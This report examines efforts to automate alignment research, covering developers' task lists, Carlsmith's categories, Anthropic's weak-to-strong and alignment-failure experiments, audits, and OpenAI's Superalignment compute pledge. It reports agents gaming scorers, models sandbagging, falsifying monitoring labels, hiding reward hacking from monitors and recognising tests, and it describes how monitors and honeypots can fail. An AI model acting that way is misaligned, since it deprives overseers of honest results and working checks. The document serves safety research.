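Some critics also complain that the developers have not said what their automated researchers would work on. In *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, the forum writer Simon argues that nobody has agreed on what alignment research agents should do. He doubts that people would work it out during the short period when such agents were capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. One reader found this argument strong but was unconvinced by several of his others.

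The complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each named tasks. In the table below, "in use" means that staff rely on AI for the task in their own work. "Under test" means that the developer has reported an experiment or a tool, but no routine use. "Hoped for" means that a developer, or someone on its staff, has described the task as future work. The last column shows whether people could check the result mainly by a score, by further experiments, or by argument alone.

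| Developer | Task for AI | Status | Source | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Write research code, monitor training runs, repair broken experiments | In use | OpenAI, September 2026 | Score |
| OpenAI | Read other models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior | In use | Pachocki's essay | Experiment |
| OpenAI | Develop defenses against dangerous AI agents | Hoped for | OpenAI, September 2026 | Experiment |
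| OpenAI | Think up, carry out and study new alignment techniques | Hoped for | OpenAI's 2022 statement | Experiment or argument |
| Anthropic | Audit models for hidden goals and other bad behavior | In use | Anthropic's research blog, Leike's essay | Experiment |
| Anthropic | Propose and test ways for a weak model to train a stronger one | Under test | Anthropic's research blog | Score |
| Anthropic | Correct safety failures by training a model further | Under test | Anthropic's research blog | Score |
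| Anthropic | Attack the classifiers that guard against biological weapons | Under test | Anthropic's roadmap | Score |
| Anthropic | Explain a model's internal activity in plain language | Under test | Anthropic's research blog | Experiment |
| Anthropic | Help people oversee other AI systems | Under test | Anthropic's research blog | Experiment |
| Anthropic | Find ways to align much more capable AI | Hoped for | Bowman's checklist | Argument |
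| Google DeepMind | Compare two versions of a model and report how its behavior changed | In use | Shah and Farquhar | Experiment |
| Google DeepMind | Audit models for sabotage and trace the cause | Under test | Shah and Farquhar | Experiment |
| Google DeepMind | Find evidence for people who check facts in AI answers | Under test | Shah and Farquhar | Score |
| Google DeepMind | Argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge | Under test | Shah and Farquhar | Experiment |
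| Google DeepMind | Create datasets and build models that score answers | Hoped for | Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Score |
| Google DeepMind | Align the next generation of AI | Hoped for | Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Argument |

Anthropic has named the most tasks, although Bowman wrote his checklist as an individual and the company has not adopted it. OpenAI's coding and experiment work is hard to compare with the rest because its figures cover the whole research organization without separating out alignment.

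Anthropic and Google DeepMind have automated auditing in similar ways. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool whose agents invent situations to test another model. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's Gram builds on Petri and makes its scenarios more realistic. Anthropic revised Petri in January 2026, partly to make it harder for models to recognize a test. Building on the same tool saves work, but a weakness in Petri's basic design could mislead both companies.

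No other developer appears to have published a comparable list. Simon writes that the vast majority of AI labs have no stated interest in devoting any resources to alignment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the six other companies an F for existential safety, which is consistent with this. A company could still use AI in its safety work without announcing it. Outside the industry, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have described a plan of this kind. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, people build agents to write code, run experiments, design evaluations and do red teaming, and they confirm that the agents are not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues think such a plan is harder to carry out than it looks.

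### How people can check each task

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the data, and what that explanation predicts. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor mathematical proof can settle the question in time, so people have to think and argue about it.

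One problem can require all three. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to stop a coding model from reward hacking and measures the problem with a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. On 1,000 test tasks, the monitor finds 120 plans to cheat before the agent changes the training and 30 afterward. This is number-go-up work. The count fell by three quarters, and anyone with both versions of the model, the tasks and the monitor can repeat the measurement.

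Normal science begins when someone asks why the count fell. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have stopped writing its plans down. A researcher can find out by examining the programs it submits, because a model that is only hiding its plans will still submit about 120 that cheat. Hiding plans is a realistic possibility. In a 2025 experiment that Carlsmith gives as an example of normal science in alignment, Baker and colleagues found that training a model not to show bad intentions in its reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it.

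The company might then ask whether the same training would keep a far more capable model honest, including one that could cheat in ways no person would recognize. Answering this is conceptual research, because nobody has such a model to test. An AI researcher could write a long, careful argument that the training would work, and another could write an equally careful argument that it would not. People could look for gaps in both, but they would have to decide which to believe before they could see whether the training worked.

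Carlsmith's categories depend on how people check the work, not on how original it is. He says relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough but does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Work can also change category. He counts early work on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, as conceptual, but Google DeepMind now runs experiments on it. He also counts Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, which includes the company's plan for handing safety work to AI, as conceptual research, the kind that will be hardest to hand over.

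Carlsmith did not sort the developers' tasks, and several could go in more than one category. But every task in the table that AI already does, or that developers are testing, is checked mainly by a score or an experiment. Developers so far only hope that AI will do the two tasks that depend mainly on argument, both of which involve aligning AI more capable than today's.

The tasks that are easiest to check may also matter less. Shah and Farquhar write that alignment tests are rarely both important and feasible. They give automated auditing as an example of a feasible test, and a test that no deceptive model could fool as an example of an important one. A developer could therefore automate many of the tasks in the table and make little progress on the problem it worries about most.

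### Starting with the work people can check

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. People have a good record of judging work in fields such as physics and biology, where they can test ideas with experiments and mathematics. Alignment researchers even have some advantages over biologists. They can look inside the models they study, change them and rerun experiments at computer speed, often with less compute than capabilities experiments need. The compute advantage could disappear if ordinary pretraining turned out to produce scheming models, because researchers might then have to try many kinds of pretraining, which is very expensive.

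He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have long disagreed in fields such as philosophy and political debate. He proposes automating experimental work first, then using a great deal of it to improve people's ability to judge the rest.

Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well themselves, would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, their method of supervising the model might also work on other questions that they cannot judge alone. In philosophy, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes.

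Carlsmith concedes that such tests are harder to design in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because there are fewer agreed answers to test against. String theorists can check one another's mathematics, so success in string theory would be only weak evidence about arguments that nobody can check that way. The planted mistakes come closer to the real problem, but they only test whether people can find errors that someone already knows about. The worrying errors in alignment would be ones that nobody has noticed.

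How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research developers need. Carlsmith expects that safely building superintelligence will require a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an "alignment MVP" without major conceptual advances. He uses Jan Leike's term, short for "minimum viable product", to mean an AI system that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research as well as top human experts. If Carlsmith is right, the tasks that developers are already testing are the right place to start, and conceptual work can wait until better AI systems can help with it.

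### The failures Carlsmith expects

Carlsmith thinks that AI systems that could seize control from people could also do top-level alignment research. So he is most interested in how people might have such a system and still fail to get good, safe research from it. He groups the main dangers under evaluation, scheming and resources.

Evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden goal. An agent might tell reviewers what they want to hear, or cheat on the test that scores its work. Reviewers might also not know how to judge a result. Google DeepMind has seen a mild form of this problem in fact-checking. Human raters did much better when AI gave them evidence, but Shah and Farquhar report that adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make raters trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy.

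Capabilities researchers face similar problems, such as models cheating on programming tasks. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve problems that affect every kind of work they want to automate. But a company that loses a capabilities experiment to an agent's cheating can spend some time and run it again, whereas it may not get a second attempt if the cheating leaves a flaw in the argument that a dangerous model is safe.

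Scheming requires stricter checks. Carlsmith compares this to code review, where a process that catches an employee's honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee is trying to hide. A scheming AI might also sandbag, deliberately doing worse research than it could. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that models could do this in machine learning experiments and research decisions without being noticed by AI monitors that had only written instructions to work from. In case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, some models falsified labels for AI monitoring. Companies might well want AI to do this labeling, and false labels could weaken the monitors meant to catch bad behavior.

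In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He thought that automated researchers, if they arrived soon, would probably resemble those models and might not scheme either. If they did scheme, he would first look for another plan. If there were none, the alternative would be to accept only work that people could check very thoroughly, while preventing the AI from doing harm in other ways. He calls that prospect scary. This approach would suit scored and experimental tasks better than conceptual ones, where people have little evidence beyond the AI's own argument.

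Ruling out scheming would not be enough, because under the definition Bowkis and colleagues use, a non-scheming agent might still occasionally cheat on an experiment.

Even willing and honest AI researchers might not be enough if they had too little time, compute or data. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith also warns of "shlep", the tedious engineering needed to fit an AI system to a particular job. He has no clever solution to these shortages and thinks developers simply have to do the work.

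### Will AI speed up capabilities research first?

Rohin Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, provided that a company devotes compute to it. Simon, replying to the philosopher Will MacAskill, expects capabilities research to speed up first. MacAskill expects a period in which people can use vast amounts of AI labor to align the next generation of models.

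Simon argues that many human researchers are good at making models faster, building datasets and setting up training environments, and that they have made rapid progress on capabilities. He thinks progress has been much slower on interpretability and on stopping attackers from hiding instructions in the text a model reads. He expects AI to follow the same pattern because people find capabilities work easier to specify and check. As evidence, he lists capabilities work that AI already does, including chip design, generating training data and finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

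Alignment is a younger field than capabilities, and companies have spent far less on it, so its slower progress may partly reflect less effort. This weakens the comparison with people. The argument about checking is stronger because it applies however much a company spends.

Shah and Simon are partly talking about different work. Shah has in mind ordinary machine learning research, which mostly falls under "number go up" and "normal science". Simon thinks such work may clear away loose sand and then hit bedrock, by which he means hard questions about agency that take a genius to answer. Shah could be right about the ordinary research and Simon about the hard questions. They would still disagree about how many of those questions there are, and nobody can settle that by experiment yet.

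OpenAI's breakdown of agent work by research phase, published in September, shows which parts of AI research are moving to AI first. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share of what the agents wrote. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

These figures probably understate how much agents help with planning, since a decision about what to study may take a paragraph while the code for the study takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

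This could hold back alignment research more than capabilities research, even if the same agents worked on both. Suppose that people must keep doing a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and that AI does everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

In a hypothetical case, AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people would. If people still do only 20% of the work on a capabilities project, because a benchmark quickly shows which ideas work, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. If they still do 50% of the work on an alignment project, because they must decide what to test and what the results mean for future models, it runs only about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the AI further would help little, since the alignment project could never run more than twice as fast as before.

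A reader of Simon's post made a similar point about checking and considered it the strongest argument against the plan. They argued that researchers would need a lot of time to tell good research from work that only looks good, both to train the AI and to verify its work. The reader often felt slowed down when using AI for mathematical proofs because its mistakes were hard to spot. They doubted that AI would speed up alignment research more than threefold and thought it might slow it down if researchers missed some mistakes. This is one person's guess from experience, but it is consistent with the complaints of OpenAI's researchers about "AI slop".

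Another reader replied that if AI is likely to help capabilities research first, people who care about alignment should start automating alignment research as soon as possible. The reader thought they would need to do this anyway, because AI companies are already racing to automate capabilities research. Starting early could also produce tools that speed up checking, such as probes that flag likely errors in an AI's answer. The reader granted that the most theoretical work would be much harder to speed up.

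This reply is convincing for scored and experimental tasks, where developers who start early can build working agents, develop tests with known answers, and learn how the agents fail. It is less convincing for conceptual research, although starting early would leave more time for experiments such as Carlsmith's.

Which of the two fields AI speeds up first is also partly a company's choice. The reader who thought checking was the main obstacle noted that Simon's argument loses its force if a company has a lead over its rivals and really tries to make the plan work. Simon agreed that he had not always addressed the best version of the plan and said he had described what was realistically happening. In OpenAI's November interviews, only the pretraining researchers credited Codex with ideas, which gives his account some support. OpenAI could test the claim properly by publishing its breakdown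 by phase and its agents' success rates separately for alignment research.

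## How anyone would tell that AI-driven alignment work had succeeded

Separate figures for alignment would show how many alignment tasks OpenAI's agents complete, but agents could complete many tasks without making any model safer. Someone therefore has to say in advance what result would count as success. None of the three developers has published such a criterion for automated alignment research as a whole, though OpenAI and Anthropic imply one in how they report progress.

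| | Implied criterion | Latest result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents complete research tasks that take people longer and longer | OpenAI's November 2026 report: agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks alone in October | Whether the completed work makes models safer |
| Anthropic | A model's score on a known failure improves | 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score closed, depending on the failure | Whether the model behaves as well outside the test |
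| Google DeepMind | None stated | None | What would count as success |

OpenAI wrote in September that success rates on researchers' tasks could be a better indicator of research progress than the amount of code, but that they are complex to develop and validate. These rates measure how often an agent does what a researcher asked. Anthropic's measure is closer to the aim of alignment research, because it depends on how a model behaves after the agents have worked on it. Two Anthropic experiments show how much can be learned from such a measure.

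### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In the April 2026 experiment, the main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The weak "teacher", which stood in for people, made many mistakes. Researchers trained the strong "student" on the teacher's judgments and looked at how far the student surpassed its teacher. They measured this as the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

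The best possible score is what the same student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student scores 65%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

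The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they partly chose methods by their scores on the final test. A fairer test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts the gain at half a point. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the paper calls it one of the best and lists its original score as 0.78. If the paper is right, Anthropic has not reported a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgments poorly, and they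 tried only one way of doing so. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data, which would explain the failure to transfer equally well.

### A precise criterion that a shortcut can meet

Suppose a company promised: "By December 31, our automated researchers will find a training method that recovers at least 90% of the performance gap on math. We will test the method on problems whose answers the researchers have not seen, including harder ones from another source." Because the promise has a date, a number and a hidden test, an outsider with access to the test could show whether the company had kept it.

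In Anthropic's math task, a model reads proposed solutions and decides whether each is correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one. If five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, for example, a model can accept the five and reject the other three without checking any of the reasoning. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible student 90%, and this rule 88%. The rule then recovers 28 of the 30 percentage points between the teacher and the best possible student, or 93% of the gap.

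But the aim was to learn how people could train a system that knows more than they do, and the agent had skipped the teacher. The rule would also fail when people most needed help, because the most common answer would be wrong if a powerful model made the same mistake in most of its attempts.

On math and coding, Wen and colleagues found that methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test sets, drawn from another source, that were meant to catch them. On the coding task, some agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and reported the result. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to infer the correct answer. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game, but they predicted none of these hacks. They disqualified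 the ones they detected.

The company could also require that the score collapse when researchers replace the teacher's judgments with random ones. The most-common-answer rule would fail that test. Some legitimate methods would also fail it, because they draw out what the student already knows and need little from the teacher. The company would then have to decide which methods count, and an outsider could no longer check the promise from the score alone.

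### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The August 2026 experiment, in which agents worked on ten common failures, had stronger protections. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. Each failure had three to five tests, because the researchers found that when agents trained against a single test, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

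Chen and colleagues reported that, on small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, 82% on deception and 96% on reward hacking. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and appeared on almost every failure in audits with Petri, which no one had used to choose among the methods. These two results are better evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave.

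For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. In one deception case, Anthropic reported that agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

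The conditions favored the agents. People submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and the researchers reported the highest score, which luck inflates. The scoring rule added to this advantage because a method that missed on a single test scored zero, and people had no chance to fix theirs. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. Even on deception, Anthropic reported the best agent method as only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them.

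They also gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may not need an experienced researcher to suggest a direction on problems like these. But people had already chosen the failures and the tests, which is a large part of directing research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since narrowed the claims they made in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version that Anthropic hosted. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and says the methods "largely" preserve a model's abilities.

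The most ambitious part of the experiment tested whether a model could align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early Opus was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on Epoch's capabilities index against Sonnet 5's 156. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change how Opus trained on it. It had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any data that significantly worsened any of them, made Opus more likely to notice it was being tested, or made Opus refuse harmless requests more often.

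In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic described this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic trains its released models to avoid much more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not apply to alignment overall. Sonnet 5 was also working directly to improve its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

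Chen and colleagues list several other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves when people use it. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do afterward to make the model more capable. They checked general ability only in math, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so they could have missed a method that made a model worse at programming. Some failures are so new or rare that no test exists, which leaves agents with no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works on something for days, and agents could not try 150 methods in a weekend if each result took that long.

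Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The same model without a score

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They gave an agent a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Researchers who had written the papers graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

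The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which did very well in the August experiment. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing credits. One of their two research questions, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it learned from.

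The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches, and then abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. After a few detectors failed, the second agent wrote a paper arguing that no detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

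The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. A reliable AI reviewer could provide the score that open-ended research lacks. This experiment cannot show that the reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them.

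Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes, but more capable models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the agents seem to have failed without cheating.

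Together with the August experiment, this result shows that Opus 4.8 could outdo experienced researchers when a program told it within the hour whether an idea had worked, but could not tell a good paper from a poor one when it had to judge for itself. For work that requires such judgment, grading by people who already know the answer is a reasonable success criterion. Researchers could use it on alignment questions, but only on those that someone has already answered.

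### Whether an audit can find misalignment

Even if an agent's experiments are sound, people still need a trustworthy way to tell whether the resulting model is aligned. Recent failures give reason to doubt the present methods. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It looked for but could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one incident. Such reasoning has become less common in its newer models, and Anthropic suspects that changes in training are responsible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations also missed severe misalignment in a version of a model saved during training. That version showed a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

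One reason is that alignment is harder to test than capability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure what it will do when it has the chance to misbehave. Solving a difficult problem proves that a model can do it, but behaving well in 1,000 test situations doesn't prove that it will behave well in others.

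How much a good result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test would catch a misaligned model. Redwood Research makes this point about developers' assessments, and simple arithmetic shows its size. Let *p* be the chance that a model is misaligned before the test and *r* the share of misaligned models that the test catches. If the test never flags a well-aligned model, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned after all is

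*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing. If it passes a test that catches 90% of misaligned models, that chance falls to about 1%, but if the test catches only 20%, it falls only to about 8%. The audit report would read "no misalignment found" in both cases.

Researchers can estimate *r* by planting bad models and seeing whether an audit finds them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did this with Anthropic's own methods in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but three models are too few to estimate a rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which would have made them much harder to catch.

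Concealment is also hard to study. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers do not yet have them. A model that makes a false statement may be trying to mislead someone, but it may also be mistaken or have misread its instructions. When Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, they found that ambiguous instructions explained its behavior. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

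A capable model may also recognize a test and change its behavior. In one set of audits, Anthropic drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but it conceded that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. A model that notices a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse because it took the test for a measure of its strategic skill. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model always behaves somewhat worse outside tests than in them.

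Google DeepMind's partial answer is the honeypot, an opportunity for sabotage that researchers build from situations models have encountered in real use. A well-aligned model would be very unlikely to take it. Shah and Farquhar think honeypots may catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. This fits their broader complaint that alignment tests are rarely both tractable and important. Petri is tractable, but they are unsure whether automated auditing matters for existential safety. The same doubt applies to the August experiment's success criterion.

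Developers with better tests for single models would still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could make developers overconfident that a system is safe, even if each study is correct. For example, if copies of one model designed ten studies that all agree, a shared blind spot could mean that the ten provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to reliably do tasks that have no clear success criterion.

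Anthropic hopes that if agents find weak-to-strong training methods that work across many fields, developers could eventually use them to train agents to judge progress on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. The production trial on Sonnet 4 has not supported this hope so far, but it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

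## What developers have pledged in computing power and staff, and what became of it

Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost very little for a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Doing such research all year with thousands of agents on the newest models would take chips that the company could otherwise use to build its next model. OpenAI is the only one of the three developers that has publicly said how much compute it would set aside for such research. It did so in July 2023, and less than a year later it disbanded the team that had expected to use that compute.

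### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and said it had no way to control such a system. It expected training on human feedback to stop working because people cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. It wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

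The team would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI had proposed much the same in 2022, without a date or a budget.

1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. AI systems would help to evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how a model that people supervise on some tasks behaves on tasks they can't supervise.
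2. Validate the resulting model, using automated searches for bad behavior and for problems in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

Anthropic's recent weak-to-strong training, automated audits and planted saboteurs are all work of these kinds.

OpenAI's announcement covered tasks, a date, resources and a success criterion, which makes it a fuller plan than any of the three developers has now. The criterion, given in a footnote, was that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is imprecise, but the judges would have been outside OpenAI. The four-year goal was a target, since OpenAI warned that it might not succeed, but OpenAI committed the compute without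 conditions.

### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

At the launch, Leike wrote that 20% of compute "is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). Whether he was right depends on how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, because the pledge covered only compute secured "to date" and does not grow as the company buys more chips.

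The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases.

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge, and it spreads the 20 pledged units evenly over four years while its total compute triples every year. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured.

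| Year | Total compute | Compute for alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |

Over the four years, alignment gets 20 units out of 4,000, or 0.5%. A promise of 20% of each year's computing power would have required 800 units, forty times as much. Growth explains only part of the difference. Even if the company bought no more chips, alignment would get only 5% of each year's computing power, because the 20 units have to last four years.

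The schedule was also unclear. A person familiar with the team's work said nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

In the example, 20 units every year would total 80, and the team's share would fall from 20% to 0.7%. If the company instead held back most of the compute, the team might get one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, and its share would never rise above 1%. That schedule would also be bad for research, because a team uses early experiments to decide what to try next. Outsiders could not show that the company had broken its pledge until the fourth year ended, which for OpenAI is July 2027.

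### Leike's resignation and the missing compute

The team published some research, including experiments released in December 2023 in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one, the setup that Anthropic's agents later worked on. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Goldman (2024), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

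Leike gave his reasons in a thread on X on May 17, a day after he stopped work. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes more of the thread. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment, and he doubted that it was on course to get these right. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

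Four days later, Kahn reported that about six people familiar with the team's work had told him it never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below 20%. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said that the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

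Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

These sources all spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs and others for their shares in the company, and they knew the team's side better than the reasons for the refusals. But Leike had already described the shortage under his own name, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions, although releasing a single figure could have rebutted the story. Kahn's report shows that OpenAI never treated the 20% as a budget for the team, which had to compete for chips every quarter like everyone else. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the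 literal pledge, which had three years left to run.

OpenAI had not pledged a specific number of staff, so dissolving the team broke no numerical promise. It also lost safety researchers outside that team. Kahn counted at least six others who had recently left, and in August Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left.

### How OpenAI restated the promise

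Altman first agreed with Leike. "We have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it," he wrote, according to Business Insider. The next day, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer reply, saying that OpenAI had to raise its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model" and would accept release delays if a model took longer to meet its safety bar. Kahn thought the reply put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

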